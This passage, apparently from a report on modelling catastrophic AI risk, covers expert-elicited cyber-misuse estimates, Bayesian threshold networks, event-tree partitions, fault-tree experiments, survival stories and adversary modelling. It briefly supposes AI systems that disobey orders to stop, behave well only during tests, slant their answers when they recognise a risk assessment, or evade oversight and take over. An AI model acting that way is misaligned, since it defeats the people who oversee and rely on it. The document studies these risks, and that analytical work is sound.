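The hardest part is estimating what AI adds. The best evidence would come from trials that compare people working with and without AI, but these are expensive and their results soon go out of date. The team therefore uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and asks experts to translate the scores into risk estimates.

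An expert estimates how likely a given type of attacker would be to complete this step of the attack with full access to an AI system, assuming that a certain task is the hardest the system can reliably solve. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve, which gives an estimate for any AI system with a known score, including systems that don't exist yet.

For each point on the curve, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

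In the last step, a computer fits a probability distribution to each answer and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw takes all its factors from one expert's answers, which avoids mixing answers from different respondents, as happened in Froolow's survey and nearly halved the average.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. It used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws. The best AI systems of October 2025 solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

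Expected yearly losses were higher with AI at that level than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, but this result depends heavily on judgment because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

The team also calculated how much each factor contributed to the increase by comparing the logarithms of the ratios. In the invented example, the number of attackers would account for 34% of the increase and the damage per success for 12%. No factor dominated across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The team also found no clear sign in the models that AI would lead ransomware gangs to move from small companies to large ones.

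In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One explanation is that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another is an artefact of the method. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose the estimate without AI has a best guess of 2 attacks, a range of 1 to 15, and a mean of 4. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the best guess to 3 but gives a range of only 2 to 4, the mean falls to 3, even though the estimator expects AI to increase the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues found that their estimators often narrowed the range in this way.

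There is also some evidence against the espionage result. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). One campaign isn't enough to show that total losses from espionage have risen, but it makes it harder to believe that AI mainly hindered such groups.

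### Language models as simulated experts

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates whose ranges narrowed. The team had it play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds for eight of the nine scenarios, and one human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only in the remaining scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 specialists for it, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each person could give up to 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds.

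Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

If the human experts were right, the other eight results may be far too low. But there is no record of real outcomes to show which group was closer, and both groups' answers had problems. One human expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, even though, according to the prompt, it could do everything the weaker one could.

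In separate tests, the simulated experts' estimates moved in the right direction when the team made the attackers stronger or the defences better, and they closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. These tests show that the estimates are coherent, but not that they are accurate. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

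### Has a threshold been crossed?

Many developers' thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and they treat an AI model as either over the threshold or safe. Jackson, Raman and colleagues instead propose a Bayesian network that gives the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. Some of its nodes represent what AI can do and how attackers behave. Others represent defences; the SaferAI models leave out how defences respond to AI.

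In an invented example, the threshold is a doubling of losses from phishing within a year. Crossing it depends on whether AI can write convincing messages and whether email filters are strong.

| AI writes convincing messages | Filters | Chance that losses double |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 50% |
| Yes | Strong | 10% |
| No | Weak | 10% |
| No | Strong | 2% |

Suppose the chance that AI can write such messages is 60% and the chance that filters are strong is 50%. The network then gives a 20% chance that losses double. If a test shows that AI can write the messages, the chance that losses double rises to 30%. If email companies respond by improving their filters, raising the chance that filters are strong to 90%, the chance that losses double falls to 14%. A regulator whose threshold for action was a 25% risk would act after the test and could stop after the improvement. AI would exceed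 a threshold based on capability alone in both cases.

The network can also be used to reason from outcomes back to causes. If losses doubled before anyone had run the test or improved the filters, the probability that the filters were weak would rise from 50% to 83%.

Real evidence for such nodes is hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues cite an industry count of phishing attacks that rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. About half of that period had passed before ChatGPT appeared, so the count can't be used to work out how much of the increase is due to AI. They also cite an experiment in which people clicked on links in 54% of AI-automated messages and 54% of messages by human experts, compared with 12% of ordinary phishing messages. This is better evidence of what AI can do, but it is little evidence of how many criminals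 will use it that way. Data can't determine whether the regulator should act at 25% or at 10%, because that is a decision about how much risk society should accept.

### Why a Bayesian network can't contain a loop

Better filters change what attackers do, and more attacks lead companies to buy better filters. It would be natural to draw an arrow each way, but a Bayesian network doesn't allow it. The network calculates the probability of any complete state of affairs by multiplying one number from each node's table:

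P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ),

where a node's parents are the nodes with arrows running into it. This works if one can put the nodes in an order in which parents always come first. In a loop, each node would have to come before the other.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose attacks are heavy with probability 0.9 if filters are weak and 0.2 if they are strong. Suppose also that filters are strong with probability 0.8 if attacks are heavy and 0.3 if they are light. Multiplying the two tables gives:

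- heavy attacks, strong filters: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- heavy attacks, weak filters: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- light attacks, strong filters: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- light attacks, weak filters: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

These are the only four possibilities, but their "probabilities" add up to 0.65.

Modelers usually handle the feedback loop between attacks and filters by giving each node a date. This month's attacks affect next month's filters, which affect attacks the month after, so every arrow points forward in time. A year of monthly steps turns two nodes into 24, and modelers have to estimate how quickly each side reacts.

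### Bands of risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto, Joe Rogero, Avyay Casheekar and Richard Mallah, adapts the reactor engineers' approach to AI and avoids precise probabilities. An assessor works through a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access or act on, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor traces pathways forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could cause them. The list covers harms from the system's incompetence as well as from its skill.

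The result is a report card that places each risk in a band and records the assumptions behind it. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework has a ten-level scale that combines severity with likelihood, and it suggests estimating likelihood as

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it | it exists) × P(harm | misuse).

If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1, their product is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If the assessor uses a band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, raising the chance of misuse by half would leave the risk in the same band. Bands therefore suit evidence this rough, but two risks in the same band can differ almost tenfold, and ten separate risks of one in 2,000 together belong in the next band up.

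Murray and colleagues worry that such a systematic search produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives only one example pathway for each of six risks, including biological weapons and gradual loss of control, and assigns no probabilities. The aim is to find points along each pathway where someone could intervene.

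Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more concerned about harms that nobody has thought of. They point out that American insurers already have to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. They propose a similar exercise for AI, in which teams of writers describe imagined catastrophes in detail and separate teams of underwriters estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost.

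### What 22 experts left unsettled

In 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the results of their risk-modelling workshop, which compared the SaferAI method with the threshold network. The participants did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk. This matters because two teams that draw the same scenario differently may produce results that cannot be compared.

Another concern is that most models assume their uncertain quantities are uncorrelated, rarely with any justification. Five quantities form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others too. SaferAI's experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. But the simulation doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, even though more people will presumably try an attack that works more often.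 Adding the missing correlations might not help, because each one is another number to guess.

Another complaint was that most of the models describe a single point in time, while attackers and defenders adapt to each other from month to month and even during a single attack. Analysts could represent some of this with nodes tied to dates or simulations of many interacting attackers and defenders, or they could rebuild their models often. Participants doubted that the field had the people and money to keep up. It is also unclear whether a fixed probability can represent an adapting attacker at all.

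Several of these models may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. They cover rare, very large losses especially poorly. Suppose a type of attack usually costs $100,000, but one in every 1,000 costs $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic damage in California's law. The average cost is then about $1.1 million, and an expert who estimates from typical cases will miss most of it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks, and recommend modelling them separately.

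Even so, the SaferAI results are not a reliable lower bound. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond to it, and both assumptions raise the estimates. The nine scenarios leave out much of the danger, but the estimates could still be too high for the part they cover.

Data could settle some of these questions, but there are no AI catastrophes to check the forecasts against. Even ordinary cybercrime records seldom note whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers use AI, finding out what attacks without it look like will also become harder. Researchers can still test parts of a model, for instance by comparing its estimate for one step with the results of a trial in which novices attempt that step with and without AI. Security companies could also check one SaferAI model's prediction that each ransomware group will launch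 noticeably more attacks once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench.

Workshop participants had mixed views on using language models to simulate experts. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so participants wanted to know whether the models could fill the gap. But Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems, especially if later ones can recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and slant their answers. Officials may also trust a human panel more, even if it is no more accurate.

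### Several models at once

The participants came closest to agreeing that the field should build several models rather than look for the best one. When models with different structures give similar answers, those answers deserve more confidence, and when the answers differ, the differences show which assumptions matter. Two models might estimate yearly damage at $1 billion and $10 billion but still rank three safeguards in the same order, and someone choosing between the safeguards needs only the ranking.

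Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models can't be weighted this way because they have no comparable track record. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share inputs. Two models that both rely on Cybench scores and the same simulated experts could easily be wrong together.

Jackson and colleagues think that rough models can already help people compare safeguards, find the pathways that contribute most to the risk, and decide which uncertainties to study next. Murray and colleagues also recommend using theirs to set priorities. Estimates that are too low can still serve these purposes if they are too low by a similar proportion for each option. Showing that an AI system is safe enough to release is more demanding because it requires an upper bound or a worst case, and Jackson and colleagues consider lower-bound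 models poorly suited to that. Europe's Code of Practice nevertheless asks developers to use their risk estimates to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

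## Branches that overlap or leave possibilities out

Models of AI misuse cover only part of the danger, so anyone who wants a total has to combine them with models of other dangers. Adding up the results works only if the branches form a partition. In symbols, the branches B₁, …, Bₙ at a chance node form a partition if

P(Bᵢ and Bⱼ) = 0 for any two different branches, and P(B₁) + … + P(Bₙ) = 1,

where every probability assumes that events have reached that node. The first condition rules out overlaps and the second rules out gaps. When both hold, the probability of a catastrophe C is

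P(C) = P(C | B₁) × P(B₁) + … + P(C | Bₙ) × P(Bₙ).

Rolling back uses the same formula, with the value of each branch in place of P(C | B).

In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe involving misuse of AI is 5%, and the chance of one involving loss of control is 4%. Each figure includes a 2% chance of a catastrophe that involves both. The total risk is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7%, but an analyst who treats the two as separate branches and adds them gets 9%. The analyst would also overestimate the risk left by a safeguard that ended misuse. If the joint catastrophes need both causes, that risk is 2%, not 4%.

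A missing branch causes a different problem. Suppose a government can fund either filters that block dangerous requests to AI systems or manual backups for power and banking. The next serious accident will be one of three equally harmful kinds, but the government's tree includes only two of them.

| Next accident | True probability | Probability in the government's tree | Losses that filters prevent | Losses that backups prevent |
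|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.50 | 0.625 | 40% | 15% |
| Loss of control | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0% | 15% |
| Chain reaction among many AI systems | 0.20 | missing | 0% | 80% |

Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the missing 0.20 goes to the other two branches. In the government's tree, filters prevent 25% of expected losses and backups prevent 15%. The true figures are 20% and 28%, so the government buys filters when backups would prevent more losses. A government that had never thought of chain reactions might not have considered backups at all.

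### Overlaps in models of AI risk

One event can involve both misuse and loss of control, which Jackson and colleagues describe as separate threat models in the literature on catastrophic AI risk. For example, thieves might tell an AI agent to break into a bank, and the agent might then attack other banks after the thieves order it to stop.

Branches can also overlap when there are many AI systems. A single system either is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended, or it isn't, but a world with ten powerful systems can contain both kinds. If each system independently has a 90% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten isn't, and in almost all of those cases some of the others are. Mixed worlds like these made the later steps of Carlsmith's chain hard to estimate.

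Gradual harm is even harder to place on a tree. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance weaken society for years, until a modest shock causes a collapse. The philosopher Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis in which banks gradually run down their reserves until they fail from a shock they could once have absorbed. Such a collapse belongs on several branches if an analyst sorts catastrophes by cause, while sorting by trigger might put it under "power cut", which leaves out the earlier harms that weakened society.

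Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway has a trigger, but a slow loss of human control may have no moment at which the catastrophe happens, and so no obvious place for a chance node. Vredenburgh adds that regulators who judge each new AI system separately could approve a set of systems that is dangerous as a whole.

### Ways to remove an overlap

One way to fix the overlap is to sort catastrophes by which event came first, as Muehlhauser did. If misuse came first in three-quarters of the joint catastrophes in the earlier example, the "misuse first" branch gets 4.5% and the "loss of control first" branch gets 2.5%, for a total of 7%. But looking only at the 2.5% would understate the value of better control, which could prevent 4 percentage points of risk. The method also needs a date for each event, which gradual harm may not have.

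A second repair is to give every combination its own branch: misuse alone (3%), loss of control alone (2%), both (2%) and neither (93%). This shows exactly what each safeguard could prevent. But the number of branches doubles with every category added, and hardly anyone will have an informed opinion about most of the combinations.

The analyst can also replace the branches with variables, as in a Bayesian network. Misuse and loss of control then become separate yes-or-no variables, and both can be "yes". Other variables can have more than two values, such as the share of powerful systems that are misaligned. To model gradual harm, a variable could track the strength of the banking system from year to year. However, such a network needs many conditional probabilities, and it no longer divides the total risk neatly into a share for each cause, which is inconvenient for a government that wants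 to split a budget that way.

### The car that wouldn't start

An analyst who knows about an overlap can fix it. Omissions are harder to fix because people tend not to notice them, even when warned that a list is incomplete.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". College students saw either the full tree or one of two pruned trees, each missing three of the six main branches, and estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. All the students read in their instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

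Someone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the figures for the tree without starting system, ignition and mischief:

| Failures out of 100 | Full tree | Pruned tree, if students had noticed the gap | Pruned tree, actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53 | 53 | about 84 |
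| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39 | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | about 16 |

The share of failures assigned to "All other problems" should have grown sixfold but only doubled. The students moved about a fifth of the missing failures there and spread the rest over the branches still shown. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. Professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

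The experiment shows that people's answers depended heavily on which branches someone had drawn. It doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, because it compared their estimates with other people's and not with repair records. This dependence is worrying for AI, where nobody can draw the full tree for comparison. Muehlhauser's probability of 0.05 for "Other", though only an illustration, is the kind of estimate that the mechanics got wrong about cars.

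*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes might not come to mind (availability). People might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count some missing causes under the branches they can see (ambiguity). Or they might trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The study found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity made it worse. It could not trace any of the effect to credibility, although the subjects had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look like. So telling AI experts not to trust a diagram probably won't help much. It might help to ask them to list causes before they see the diagram, or to remove overlaps between branches, since these leave people unsure where a cause belongs.

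### Splitting a branch makes it seem likelier

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later explained such results with support theory, published in 1994. They proposed that people judge a description by its "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

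s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Splitting A into exclusive parts A₁ and A₂ reminds people of cases they would have overlooked, so s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂), and often less.

Suppose "an attack using AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no such catastrophe" has a support of 8. The judged probability of a catastrophe is then 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. If the analyst instead asks separately about cyberattacks, biological attacks and other attacks, and each has a support of 1, the total judged probability rises to 3 / (3 + 8), or 27%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

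An analyst can therefore unintentionally raise an estimate by splitting up the ways a catastrophe might happen, or lower it by splitting up the ways people might avoid one. (Splitting a pathway to catastrophe into successive steps can instead lower the estimate, as in the dispute over Carlsmith's chain.) Neither a short list nor a long one is necessarily right. One check is to show half the experts a coarse tree and half a detailed one. If their totals differ a lot, the estimates depend heavily on the shape of the tree.

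### The trouble with "other"

A catch-all branch, like those in ASI-PATH, makes a tree exhaustive on paper, but the analyst still has to give it numbers. Suppose the listed branches have a combined probability of 0.9 and an average risk of catastrophe of 4%, and the catch-all has the remaining 0.1. If q is the risk given "other", the total is

0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × q,

which is 3.6% if q is 0 and 13.6% if q is 1. Nothing in the definition of "other" says where q lies, and the 0.1 was a guess too. Utility is even harder. One can describe a listed outcome to people and ask how bad it would be, but nobody can describe an outcome that nobody has thought of.

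Philosophers and economists study this problem under the name "unawareness". In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use the example of a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a home and wonders whether the rent will go up. Realising that interest rates might change splits the tenant's existing possibilities more finely, which they call refinement. Realising that the landlord might sell the flat adds a possibility that was not on the original list, which they call expansion.

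A catch-all seems to turn every expansion into a refinement, because the sale was part of "other" all along. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense as a general account. To define "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities in order to subtract the listed ones, and the person lacks that grasp. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever people suspect they have left out. People can sometimes tell that they are in unfamiliar territory and expect to discover new possibilities, even if they can't say what those will be. Their example is solar radiation management, a proposed way to cool the planet. Scientists can't currently predict its global effects.

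The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities after discovering a new branch: keep the ratios between the old possibilities the same. In the accident example, a government that learned of chain reactions and gave them 0.20 would lower misuse from 0.625 to 0.50 and loss of control from 0.375 to 0.30, keeping the ratio at 5 to 3. The rule does not determine how much probability the new branch should get. It can also fail if the discovery is itself evidence about the old branches. For example, an analyst who first realises that AI systems might behave well only during tests should probably raise the probability of loss of control relative to misuse. Steele and Stefánsson offer other counterexamples.

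Researchers disagree about how much of this matters for AI. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* argues that known possibilities constrain very little how to model the rest, and that work to reduce AI risk could backfire in ways nobody has listed. It concludes that estimates of how much good such work does should be severely imprecise. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* replies that unawareness is better understood as a limit on how much a person can work out. On this view, the remaining uncertainty may be vast, but it is ordinary uncertainty that precise probabilities can represent.

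The first position is strongest for someone who wants to count every consequence for everyone, far into the future. A developer choosing between two safeguards has an easier problem, because the catch-all affects the choice only if the safeguards would perform differently there. Suppose safeguard A's expected utility is 0.02 higher than B's if one of the listed branches occurs, and "other" has a probability of 0.1. B is the better choice only if its expected utility in the unlisted cases exceeds A's by more than 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.18. The developer can ask whether there is any reason to expect a difference that large without estimating q.

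### Survival stories

Most of the models described so far list ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list ways in which it could fail to. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of the premises is false, and they think this could happen in four main ways:

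- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody can build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into such systems.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful systems do have that goal, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The estimated risk is the product of each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table uses figures that Cappelen and colleagues assign to an imagined "alignment fan".

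| Story | Chance of success if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it is the first to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| Alignment | 0.50 | 0.360 |
| Oversight | 0.40 | 0.144 |
| None (humanity is destroyed) | | 0.216 |

The right-hand column adds up to 1. If each story has a 50% chance, the risk of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. These last two risks differ by a factor of 6,561, which Cappelen and colleagues describe as a disagreement about survival. The corresponding chances of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ only about threefold.

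Cappelen and colleagues think a risk below 5% is hard to defend. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still believe that alignment or oversight would work in at least 75% of the remaining cases to get the risk down to 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but they note that some of the same difficulties threaten both alignment and oversight, so the failure of one should usually lower the estimate for the other.

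#### Are the stories exclusive?

The order of the branches makes them mutually exclusive. If humanity bans a technology that was impossible anyway, the case counts as a technical plateau. Some cases remain unclear, such as AI research that stalls because nobody will fund it, which could be a technical or a cultural plateau. Cappelen and colleagues say the reader can classify these cases either way, because the total probability stays the same.

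The classification matters because the paper recommends different actions for different stories. It advises people who hope for a ban to prepare to use AI accidents to win support for one, and people who rely on oversight to try to prevent accidents. In one of its scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans further development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040.

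A single action can therefore make one story more likely and another less likely. Suppose the four chances are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a risk of 18.9%. If better monitoring raises the last from 0.4 to 0.5 but prevents the accidents that would have led to a ban, cutting the second from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk rises to 20.3%. Comparing policies requires estimating the whole chain separately for each, and Cappelen and colleagues agree that the risk given a particular strategy is probably more relevant for decisions.

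#### Are they exhaustive?

The philosopher Dung thinks Cappelen and colleagues' categories leave out a possibility. Many superhuman AI systems might exist, some or all of them misaligned, and prevent one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues had called this a limiting case of oversight, but their definition of oversight requires people to detect and disable dangerous systems, and in this case people might have no control at all.

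The paper itself suggests widening the definition or adding "other survival stories". Dung replies that this wouldn't improve the estimate, because a scenario affects the number only if the person estimating it has thought of that scenario, even if the category formally includes it. The students who saw "all other problems" on a pruned tree made a similar mistake, giving too little weight to problems the tree didn't list.

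In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept a fifth story for worlds with many AI systems. They also agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, because overlooked ways of surviving would lower the risk. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party, where illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of the reasons for staying away. The comparison is somewhat weak, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of surviving superintelligence. Arithmetic supports their view better. If a missing story would succeed 20% of the time when the other four fail, including it lowers the estimated risk by only a fifth. It would have to succeed 90% of the time to cut the risk tenfold.

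The figure might also be too low. Vredenburgh argues that accumulative risks can remain even if AI never becomes extremely powerful, so a technical plateau may not protect humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak AI systems caused extinction over centuries, that would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems were evidently powerful enough to cause it. This keeps the categories exclusive, but Dung's point applies again. A forecaster who pictured only superintelligence would overestimate the chance of a technical plateau, and the result would no longer be an upper bound.

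Dung proposes combining survival stories, which give an upper bound on the risk, with the more usual stories of destruction, which give a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. That test works only if both estimates concern the same outcome and the same period. Carlsmith's 5% was for a permanent loss of human power by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years, and count people as surviving if AI systems hold political control but leave them a good deal of personal freedom. Carlsmith's number could therefore be higher than theirs without either being mistaken.

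## Treating another agent's choice as a chance event

A tree whose branches cover every possibility exactly once can still lead to a bad choice if one of its chance nodes stands for someone's decision. The train-or-delay example assigned the rival a 0.2 probability of overtaking, but a real rival would work out whether speeding up was worth the money.

A tree can represent a rival whose behaviour depends on what the developer does, because each option can have its own probabilities. The vase seller can put the chance of theft at 1% without a sticker and 5% with one. But the tree doesn't model how the thief's decision leads to the 5%. The seller enters that number by hand, and it stays at 5% even if the thief's circumstances change.

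### States that depend on acts

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the classic theory of rational choice in 1954. In this theory, a decision-maker picks an act, and the act and the state of the world together determine the outcome. This can be drawn as a grid in which, as the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* puts it, "the agent decides the row, the world decides the column." The theory requires that the state does not depend on the act.

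That requirement can lead to bad decisions when the "world" includes other people. Suppose an AI company can hire guards for $1 million a year. Guards deter many thieves but can't stop a determined one, and an attempted theft costs the company $10 million whether or not it has guards.

| | Thieves try | Thieves don't try |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | −$11 million | −$1 million |
| No guards | −$10 million | $0 |

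The bottom row is better in both columns, so the company should not hire guards if they have no effect on the chance of an attempt. But if guards reduce the chance of an attempt from 50% to 10%, the expected cost is $2 million with guards and $5 million without.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped Savage's requirement. Skyrms (1990) gives both formulas, which for an act a and states s amount to:

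- Savage: EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a and s)
- Jeffrey: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a and s)

A tree with separate probabilities after each option uses Jeffrey's formula. Savage's formula gives the same answer if the company redraws the columns as plans that thieves might have: try regardless (10%), try only if there are no guards (40%), or never try (50%). Hiring guards doesn't change which plan the thieves have, and the expected costs again come to $2 million and $5 million. Redrawing the columns also makes it clearer that the 40% is a guess about which plan the thieves have, and thieves have reasons for their plans.

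Jeffrey's formula can also mislead, because P(s | a) can be high either because the act causes the state or because the act is a sign of it. Suppose a survey found that thieves had targeted 25% of AI companies with guards and 20% of those without. This is more likely because companies with valuable models hire guards than because guards attract thieves. A company that copied the two percentages into its tree would dismiss its guards and probably suffer more thefts. It needs to know how guards would change the risk for a company with a model as valuable as its own. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether being evidence of a good outcome should ever count in an act's favour, but here both would tell the company to take the value of its model into account.

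### A number that should be a result

In the train-or-delay example, the developer can derive the earlier 0.2 chance that the rival overtakes from the rival's aims. The rival will speed up, and overtake, if doing so costs less than the $2 billion it would gain. The developer thinks the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 billion, so the chance that the rival overtakes is 2/10.

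A derived probability changes when the rival's situation does. If a government offers the rival $1 billion towards the cost of speeding up, the probability rises to 0.3. That is above the break-even point of 0.26, so the developer should train now. If the developer can commit to ending the delay as soon as the rival speeds up, the rival's gain might shrink to $500 million and the probability to 0.05. The rival might also discover a cheaper method without the developer knowing. A tree with the probability fixed at 0.2 recommends delay in all these cases. Even publishing the tree could change the probability, since the rival would learn that the developer plans to wait.

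### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The best-documented dispute about such nodes concerns terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of the risk from 28 pathogens and toxins that terrorists might use. The assessment used probabilistic risk assessment, a method taken from reactor safety. Its event tree had 17 stages, from how often a group attacks to whether anyone detects the attack. At 12 of these stages the attackers made a choice, such as the type of target. The tree treated these choices as random events, and experts supplied the probabilities.

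A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment and published its findings in 2008. In *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the committee argued that DHS had used the probability of an adversary's choice as an input to its analysis, when it should have been an output. To supply that probability directly, experts have to work through the adversary's whole decision in their heads, and the committee saw no evidence that they had done so.

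The committee illustrated the problem with a hypothetical discovery that changed scientists' view of how deadly one of the pathogens was. Terrorists who heard about it might well change their plans, but the probabilities in the tree would not change. The committee also objected to a presentation slide that used "event tree" and "decision tree" as synonyms. It called the distinction "fundamental, not semantic", because only a decision tree lets someone choose a branch to achieve a goal.

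The results were also hard to act on because DHS had scaled them so that the 28 risks added up to 1. If an invention had cut expected deaths from every pathogen and toxin by two-thirds, none of the figures would have changed. In reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the officials who used the assessment had wanted relative risks.

One alternative in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* was to turn every node where attackers choose into a decision node, where they take the branch with the highest expected damage. The National Academies committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

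An invented example shows the difference a decision node makes. An attack on a station would do 100 units of damage, and an attack on a stadium would do 60. Experts think there is a 70% chance that attackers will choose the station. The government can either protect the station heavily, cutting the damage there to 20, or protect both places moderately, halving the damage at each.

| Protection | Damage at station | Damage at stadium | Expected damage if the chances stay at 70% and 30% | Damage if attackers choose the worse target |
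|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 88 | 100 |
| Station only | 20 | 60 | 32 | 60 |
| Both, moderately | 50 | 30 | 44 | 50 |

Protecting only the station is best according to the event tree, but with a decision node, protecting both is better, because attackers who found the station well defended would go to the stadium. An event tree could give the same answer if the experts estimated the probabilities of attack separately for each kind of protection. If they thought that heavy protection would lower the station's chance of attack to 10%, the expected damage would be 56 for protecting only the station and 44 for protecting both.

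### The case for asking the experts

DHS relied on the experts' ability to make such adjustments. It said the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when estimating probabilities, so the estimates already reflected an intelligent adversary. According to DHS, one member of the committee had accepted at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this.

DHS also criticised the committee's alternative. Attackers can take the most damaging branch only if they know which one it is, and DHS pointed out that even the government's own models, after a decade of work, might not always predict the damage correctly. The attackers' choice depends on how much damage they expect to do, and DHS had no data on those expectations.

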